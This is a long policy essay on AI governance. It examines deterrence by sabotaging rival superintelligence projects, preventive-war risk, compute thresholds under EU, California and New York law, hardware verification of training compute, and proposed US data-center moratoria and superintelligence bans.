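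A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a state would gain V from reaching superintelligence alone, and must spend K on the attempt. A rival stops the project with probability q, causing further damage D. Racing is better than giving up if

(1 − q)V > K + qD.

If sabotage destroys only the project, D is zero. A 90 percent chance of being stopped then deters the state only if the prize is worth less than ten times the cost of the attempt, and a government that expects world dominance would surely value it more. To deter such a government, the saboteur would need to be almost certain of success or to threaten damage well beyond the AI program. A threat of wider damage is harder to believe because carrying it out is more likely to bring war on the saboteur.

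Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose safer methods if recursion were the activity most likely to provoke an attack. If it continued despite repeated warnings, others would at least know its intentions. These benefits are plausible, but delaying and steering a race is less than the name "mutual assured malfunction" suggests.

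### Whether rivals can observe AI progress

This strategy assumes that governments can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks they could easily misjudge this. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was nearing superintelligence, when it was really preparing a nationwide cloud service. American sabotage of that harmless project could provoke retaliation. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and the government would respond too late or not at all.

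Tracking a rival's chips and data centers reveals little about new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers spent on frontier models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them. DeepSeek was publishing its work openly at the time, and a secret government project would presumably be harder to follow.

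Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too fast for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do. The work is also spread out, with at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models by his count, some of them at several sites. Chinese companies publish more of their models, but their close ties to the government probably make them harder to infiltrate. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to understate its progress, using disinformation if necessary.

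Spying on a rival's AI project can increase tensions. A spy who learns how advanced the project is may also learn how to overtake it, so the rival cannot tell whether the spying is meant to monitor its progress or steal its work. If each government expects the other to attack at the first sign of a breakthrough, each also has a reason to attack before the evidence is clear.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence for it, not MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, states would have the same poor information and no agreed escalation ladder or inspections to restrain them. This is a good answer if states would act on their suspicions anyway. But a government that has adopted sabotage as a policy and prepared the means can attack more quickly on a mistaken estimate. Inspections would reduce this danger, but Arnold notes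 that some of the tools MAIM needs for them do not exist. Until they do, both sides would depend on espionage.

### When fear leads to a preventive attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to become stronger. The rival may promise not to exploit its future strength, but it can't guarantee that it will keep that promise. In the usual theory, attacking early is more tempting when the expected shift in power is larger, faster and more lasting, and when the attack is likely to succeed with losses the attacker can bear.

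In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A state might attack to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. They identify the factors that affect the pressure to attack and consider how each applies to AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that the risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will be extremely powerful.

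Import AI concludes from this that explaining powerful AI to politicians, which seems obviously right, may also make them more willing to fight over it. MAIM has the same problem, because its threats are credible only if leaders believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and that belief also makes a preventive war more likely. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want China to become more worried about a race to superintelligence. That worry might lead to either a negotiated slowdown or an attack.

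Leaders could also overestimate how much a rival would gain from AGI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are smaller than people assume, because armies adapt to their opponents and even a perfect intelligence would face many of the obstacles that make it hard to defeat a great power quickly. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable all of a major power's nuclear weapons, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive the attempt. A government that accepted these arguments would have less reason to race in secret or to attack a rival that did.

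Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which is far behind in AI, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading countries' projects or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development might reassure Russia, but only if Russia could see that both were keeping to it.

Some RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also seeks to discourage conflict through resilience, without disrupting American technological progress. Fortifying AI projects conflicts directly with MAIM, whose supporters warn that rivals could see it as a drastic escalation.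 Protected nuclear forces made a first strike less attractive during the Cold War, and a protected AI project might have the same effect, but it might also persuade a rival to attack before the protection was complete.

### The CNAS report and its headlines

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers how the United States might respond if China were about to develop AGI first. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the report. He does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive, but supposes that it is imminent or already exists and considers the consequences. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so.

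The report also rejects one of MAIM's premises, that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. Stokes argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength and influence, and might fail. He considers how AGI could change the balance of power through economic growth, control of information, new weapons, political upheaval and the loss of human control over AI, and looks for limits on each effect.

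One of his nine recommendations is that policymakers hold a scenario exercise to "test when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI. In others, he calls for diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress toward AGI. Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft would narrow China's lead without destroying anything, and the MAIM defender quoted above considers it arguably a form of sabotage.

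Many readers will know the report from headlines about it. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented it as a call for an attack. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, also treated strikes as the report's recommendation. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, were more careful. However, Wilkins also wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, an assumption the report expressly avoids.

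The headlines did have some basis, since Stokes discusses cyberattacks and bombing among the options of a state that has fallen behind. He suggests that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, a more hopeful view than Wildeford and Delaney's. According to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he urges the government to plan for extreme measures that include strikes, but calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He can therefore fairly be said to "consider" strikes but not to "propose" them.

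Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would respond to an attack on its data centers with missiles against the US mainland, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but anyone running the kind of exercise Stokes recommends would have to take such a response seriously.

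## Regulating large training runs and chips without a halt

Governments can also use compute to oversee AI development while letting it continue. The usual tool is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties, such as testing a model and reporting it to a regulator. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same chip monitoring as halting it. He adds that this monitoring matters less to governments that accept lower assurance and rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports. Most laws now in force take this lighter approach.

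### Why regulators count computation

Like the draft treaty, these laws use compute as a stand-in for abilities that nobody can test before training. Developers know in advance roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve the chips and the money. A developer that expects to cross a threshold can, for example, improve its security before there are any weights to steal. Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best measure available for deciding which general-purpose models to examine more closely.

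Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to manipulate. A developer might adjust a model's score on a particular test to escape regulation, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

Thresholds spare small developers because compute is expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million and that of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at $70 million. Those figures assume a low rental price and leave out staff and experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that only a few companies will be able to carry out frontier training runs in the coming years, and each only once or twice a year. However, compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers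 smaller firms.

Training compute has also been a fairly good guide to which models most need testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones but said that the most advanced language models had consistently used the most training compute. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that larger initial training runs were still improving models.

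### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act uses two thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however much compute its training took. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

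The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can fall due before any training has happened.

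The Act allows a developer to contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the developer has to supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

These duties began in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market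 access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

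California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's higher figure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

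Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. It applies to large developers above the same revenue threshold and requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training a model.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

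Developers can estimate a run's compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. A parameter is, for this purpose, one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, this gives

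training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At the cautious rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about three and a half months to finish it.

| Rule | Threshold | The example run | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 360 times the threshold | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material |
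| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 times the threshold | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 36 percent of the threshold | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | 36 percent of the threshold | None |

The company would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the two states' threshold. It would have to stop at about 4 trillion to stay under the higher of the EU's thresholds.

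Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N counts only the parameters each token uses. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the run would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

The EU and California both count the compute used for training after the main run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because in 2024 it typically added about 1 percent to the total, and because developers who adapt existing models would have to recalculate constantly. That was reasonable when later training was so small. But if the example company spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the original run, leaving it out would miss half of the total.

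### Checking the hardware

Regulators still take developers' word for these figures. Ansari examined 20 ways hardware could help regulators check the figures, and rated each by its most advanced publicly documented version. A rating of "near-term" means the measure needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Some of the most relevant measures are below.

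| Measure | How it works | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | The provider checks how many chips a customer used and for how long | Deployable now |
| Workload monitoring | Software recognizes AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity | Deployable with cooperative providers; near-term against evasion |
| Customer checks | The provider establishes who is renting large amounts of compute, and why | Near-term |
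| Location verification | Trusted servers time a chip's replies to confirm that it is nearby | Near-term in software; research for versions that resist tampering |
| Operation counters | The chip keeps a secure count of the operations it performs | Research |
| Licenses and off-switches | The chip slows down or stops unless an authority renews its license | Research |
| Built-in network limits | The chip communicates slowly with chips outside an approved group | Speculative |

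Cloud companies already collect usage records to bill their customers, so a regulator could start with those records. A provider could warn the authorities as a customer's total usage approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. But its records do not cover chips that companies run on their own premises, or the same customer's account at another provider. Ansari cites a calculation that a customer could disguise the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Catching this would require providers to share information with one another.

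Customer checks resemble banks' identity checks. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required them for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposals for such checks usually include their own compute threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks only for customers renting enough compute to train a model the bill covered. A customer who split a job among several providers might never have been checked.

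In one set of tests, software for monitoring workloads identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. No one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. That accuracy may also be too low where training is rare. If 1 percent of jobs were AI training, and the software classified both training and other jobs correctly 95 percent of the time, about five in six of its alarms would be false. Power use is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of AI training, since climate models and other scientific programs also use large clusters for long periods.

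Location verification relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a coded message within two milliseconds, it cannot be more than 300 kilometers from the server that sent it. A slower answer could be due to ordinary network delays rather than distance, so the system needs servers in many places. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that several dozen would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support such a check.

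Limits built into chips could do more, but they are much less developed. One design spreads thousands of small security circuits across a chip, and each circuit disables part of the chip when a license runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The H100 also has counters that record operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

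By one estimate, secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, so a program started now would take five and a half to eight years. The H100's protected mode, which can prove to an outsider what a chip is running, also does not yet work across many chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

Ordinary regulation does not need perfect hardware. Ansari argues that regulators of commercial companies only need to make cheating cost more than compliance, whereas a treaty has to deal with governments that have laboratories for taking chips apart. The measures available today therefore suit domestic law much better than a treaty. Stronger measures also bring political problems, because an authority able to shut down chips remotely could misuse that power, and countries that import their chips may refuse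 to give chip-making countries such control.

### What training compute leaves out

Accurate counting would not help much if compute were a poor guide to risk. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute is a poor guide and that existing thresholds are likely to fail. At the time, no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A FLOP threshold also treats two models with the same count alike, even if one has had extensive safety training and the other none.

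Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best average score of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The example therefore shows that better data and methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, but does not show that they can outweigh a 22-fold one.

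Improvements made after the main training run are a more serious problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some improvements take almost no training, such as connecting the model to a search tool or giving it a whole book to read along with the question. Hooker warns that a user could supply sensitive biological data in this way.

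Reasoning models widen this gap. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. An older model given 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it without further research on how to use it, but the paper reproduces results in which scores kept rising as compute increased 10,000-fold.

Regulators cannot simply add inference compute to the total, because the same model would then fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. The paper tentatively suggests keeping 10²⁶ FLOP for initial training and adding a lower threshold for some systems, presumably those that reason at length. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing inference compute.

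Developers can also get around compute thresholds by building on existing models, and Ansari summarizes several ways to do this from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Someone can fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further for a particular purpose, typically with less than 1 percent of the original compute. Fine-tuning is so common that regulators could not realistically track all of it. A company can also train a small model below the threshold and enlarge it later, or use distillation to transfer abilities from a larger model.

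Compute thresholds also work poorly for specialized models. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker notes that one protein model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half the total.

Hooker recommends a threshold that changes each year based on the models released, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay to recommend similar changes. Cohere has a stake in the rules because it develops AI models, and Hooker led its research lab, but neither fact makes her technical points wrong.

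### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a crude guide to risk. It predicts a model's error on its training task, which predicts its abilities, which predict the harm it could do, and each step adds uncertainty. They argue that a compute threshold should only decide which models get a closer look, and that tests of a model's abilities should then decide which precautions it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute thresholds as a basis for high-stakes decisions but supports them as a first filter.

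Other areas of law already use thresholds that are only a rough guide to harm, such as the EU rules for very large online platforms, which apply at 45 million monthly users. Hooker's alternatives, such as measures of performance, may describe risk better, but a regulator cannot apply most of them before a model exists.

This reply works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since an unnecessary notification and some testing are a small burden for a large company. It is weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because the filter doesn't flag a model below the threshold. The EU can designate such a model, but only after someone notices it. The defense therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in models trained with a lot of compute.

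Regulators have answered some of the criticism. Hooker complained in 2024 that governments had not said how to measure FLOP, and the Commission's guidelines now describe two methods, one based on the hardware used and one on the model's design. The Commission also raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models to 10²³ FLOP, after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were academic and nonprofit research projects. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on the legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For the example model, the cutoff would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-third rule spares ordinary businesses but also exempts nearly all fine-tuning.

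The Commission has not changed the 10²⁵ figure, although it could do so without new legislation. France and Germany pushed to raise it in 2025, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported a revision, according to the regulatory news service MLex. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that dozens of models would soon cross the threshold and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act, including duties for high-risk uses of AI, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

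The number of regulated models could grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The EU's 36 evaluators seem few for that many models, and the expectation that thresholds would affect only a handful of companies seems less certain.

Raising the threshold would reduce the work, but Heim and Koessler point out that better methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips, which bring in more small developers, are a reason to raise it. A threshold that follows the frontier, as Hooker proposes, keeps the number of regulated models manageable. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover every such model would also cover many harmless ones, and one study that Ansari cites found that doing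 so could seriously disrupt ordinary academic and business use of AI.

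## Moratoria on building AI data centers

A moratorium on building data centers applies regardless of what their owners plan to run in them, which makes it blunter than a compute threshold, which takes effect when a developer plans a large training run. In the United States, towns and counties have adopted most of the moratoria so far, usually because residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. In 2026, two members of Congress proposed a national moratorium and gave the dangers of AI itself as a main reason.

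### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version in June. The Senate text opens with several pages of warnings from AI executives and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

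The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, and work already under way would have to stop. Existing data centers could keep running. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cool their hardware with liquid. AI chips draw a lot of power and run hot, so an inspector could recognize most large AI sites by this equipment.

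The pause would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. Federal officials would have to approve AI products as safe before their release. Workers would have to share in the wealth that AI creates, and the government would need policies to prevent job losses. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to lift the moratorium expressly. This last condition is the only one with much legal force, since a later Congress could end the pause by repealing the moratorium.

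The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would probably cover America's allies at first, along with China, because even the EU's AI Act does not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing general-purpose models.

The bill began with little support. When more than 200 climate groups asked Congress for a moratorium in December 2025, even progressive lawmakers did not endorse one, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*. The Senate bill still had no cosponsors in April, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026). By late summer the House version had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat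 on that committee, supports a national moratorium, but party leaders had not endorsed one when E&E News published *Pallone plots data center crackdown*.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members gathered outside the Capitol to demand that Congress pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump, whose administration promotes data center construction, could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

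### A bill against superintelligence itself

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The table compares the two bills. Details of the second come from *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) and the September 3 announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

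| | Data center moratorium | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | None | Building or deploying superintelligence |
| Temporary pause | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more |
| What ends the pause | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centers | A fully staffed Department of AI with clear rules |
| Afterward | Conditions on each new data center | Developers of advanced AI need a charter from the department |
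| Other countries | No hardware exports to countries without comparable laws | The United States seeks international agreements |

The second bill is much better aimed at catastrophic risk. It would restrict training on chips that companies already own but let them keep building data centers for other purposes. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. But its pause uses the same 10²⁵ FLOP figure as the EU's systemic-risk rule, so it has the weaknesses of any compute threshold.

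The permanent ban also depends on a loose definition. It would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). This definition would include AGI. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill might permanently ban a product already on sale.

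### What became of state and local moratoria

At least 100 localities had approved moratoria by July 2026, and at least 15 states had considered one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The state bills have mostly failed or shrunk. New Hampshire's did not pass, and South Dakota chose to let local governments decide, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The proposals differed widely in scope. Their thresholds ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 50 megawatts in South Dakota, and a Wisconsin proposal would have stopped existing data centers from operating, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

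Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. In April its legislature voted to freeze approvals for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The state did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council, as Data Center Watch (2026) noted in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*.

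In June, New York's legislature passed a moratorium that also had a 20-megawatt threshold, after shortening it from three years to one. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a milder one by executive order, suspending state permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. The order affects little existing industry, as the headline of the Associated Press report *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (Izaguirre, 2026) indicates, but developers had been asking to connect more large projects to the state's grid. The legislature's stricter bill was still on its way to Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

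New York's order applies to data storage, cloud computing and content delivery, and exempts manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*. It was plainly not written with dangerous AI in mind. A 50-megawatt data center could hold the equivalent of about 46,000 H100s, assuming the largest existing site's ratio of chips to power and typical overhead for cooling. At the cautious rate used earlier, those chips would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months. A threshold that makes sense for a power grid can therefore still allow someone to train a frontier model.

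### What a building pause can serve

Hochul defended her order by saying that progress should not bring higher utility bills, depleted water or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Pallone talks about power bills, air and water. The campaign group Food & Water Watch asks supporters to write to Congress backing the Sanders bill, and its model letter, *Congress*, does not mention catastrophic risk.

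Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat" when he announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed "the future of humanity" among the things the bill would protect. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although she still spoke of existential harm to society.

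A pause on construction is best suited to local complaints, because data centers themselves make the noise and use the water and power. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* reports that data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and that Pew Research expects this to rise 133 percent by 2030. A long national pause would prevent much of that increase, but it would not undo price rises that existing sites have caused.

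A moratorium would do less for people who fear losing their jobs to AI. The models that might replace them would stay in use, although a shortage of computing power could make those models more expensive and slow their spread. Construction workers would lose work immediately. A moratorium would not withdraw existing models or forbid training runs, so it could reduce catastrophic risk only by slowing the growth of computing power.

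### How much it would slow AI

A moratorium on building data centers would not immediately limit the largest training runs. Running the largest existing site at full capacity for three months would supply nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 50 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that today's largest runs probably exceed. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, a company starting from 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than two years to need more than that. It would reach the limit sooner if its runs are already larger. It would also have to stop using the site for anything else during the training run.

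Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and they would notice the shortage earlier in that work. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services." That is a real harm, but the same shortage is how the measure would slow training, since companies that kept serving their customers would have fewer chips left for new models. The bill does not distinguish between the two uses, so it would limit a hospital's access to a finished model as readily as a laboratory's attempt to train a more dangerous one. An international cap on training runs would avoid much of that harm.

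If the freeze eventually held training runs at a constant size, methods would still improve. The low estimate given earlier is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year. Together with larger runs, that now brings a 15-fold improvement each year. The freeze would leave only the threefold part, so progress that now takes one year would take about two and a half. If methods instead cut the compute needed sixtyfold a year, the high estimate, the same progress would take about one year and five months. These figures somewhat understate the delay, because researchers also need compute to test new methods.

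### Whether construction would move

Developers can easily avoid a state moratorium by building in another state, and Brookings expects such measures to do little to slow projects already under way nationally. The federal bill would apply in every state, so the dispute over it is about whether developers would build in other countries instead. Yudkowsky objects to local bans on the grounds that a superintelligence trained abroad would be just as deadly, and that objection also applies to a national ban.

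Nathan Leamer, who heads the advocacy group Build American AI, argues against the bill in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a moratorium pauses only American AI, and that China will build every megawatt the United States does not. China can add power plants quickly, he writes, and its local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for AI data centers that use Chinese chips.

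Leamer names no project that moved to China after Americans blocked it, and there are reasons to doubt that many would. US export rules forbid American companies from taking their best chips there. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI chips, which they need to train models in addition to electricity and land, and canceling a data center in Virginia would not give them more. Leamer's figures also suggest that local opposition has had a limited effect so far. It blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in two years, while the largest cloud companies were spending close to $400 billion a year.

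Construction could more plausibly move to friendly countries. If American companies could not install new chips at home, they might build in Canada or the Persian Gulf, or the chipmakers might sell to someone else. The export ban is meant to prevent this, and without it the moratorium would mostly change where the chips went. If the ban were in place, the remaining risk would be that China catches up using its own chips. If the five big US owners stayed at 71 percent of the 2025 total while China tripled its 5 percent every year, China would need more than two years to match them. It could match their best models sooner, because that takes only one large enough cluster. The bill's opponents are right that a long pause by one country would erode its lead, but they are wrong to treat every unbuilt data center as a gain for China.

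### Time and bargaining power

Sanders says a moratorium would "give us time" to understand the risks of AI, according to ArcaMax. His office describes the aim as slowing AI so that democracy can catch up. By the estimates above, the delay could be worthwhile, especially if methods improve slowly. But it would be temporary, and companies could build quickly once the moratorium ended.

The bill would also give Congress bargaining power. AI companies can usually wait while lawmakers argue about regulation, but under a moratorium they could not expand until Congress acted, so they would have a strong reason to accept new rules. The bill's long list of conditions weakens this incentive. A company might agree to safety reviews in return for permission to build, but if it also had to wait for laws on job displacement, union labor and the sharing of its wealth, it might prefer to spend its money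 on getting the moratorium repealed.

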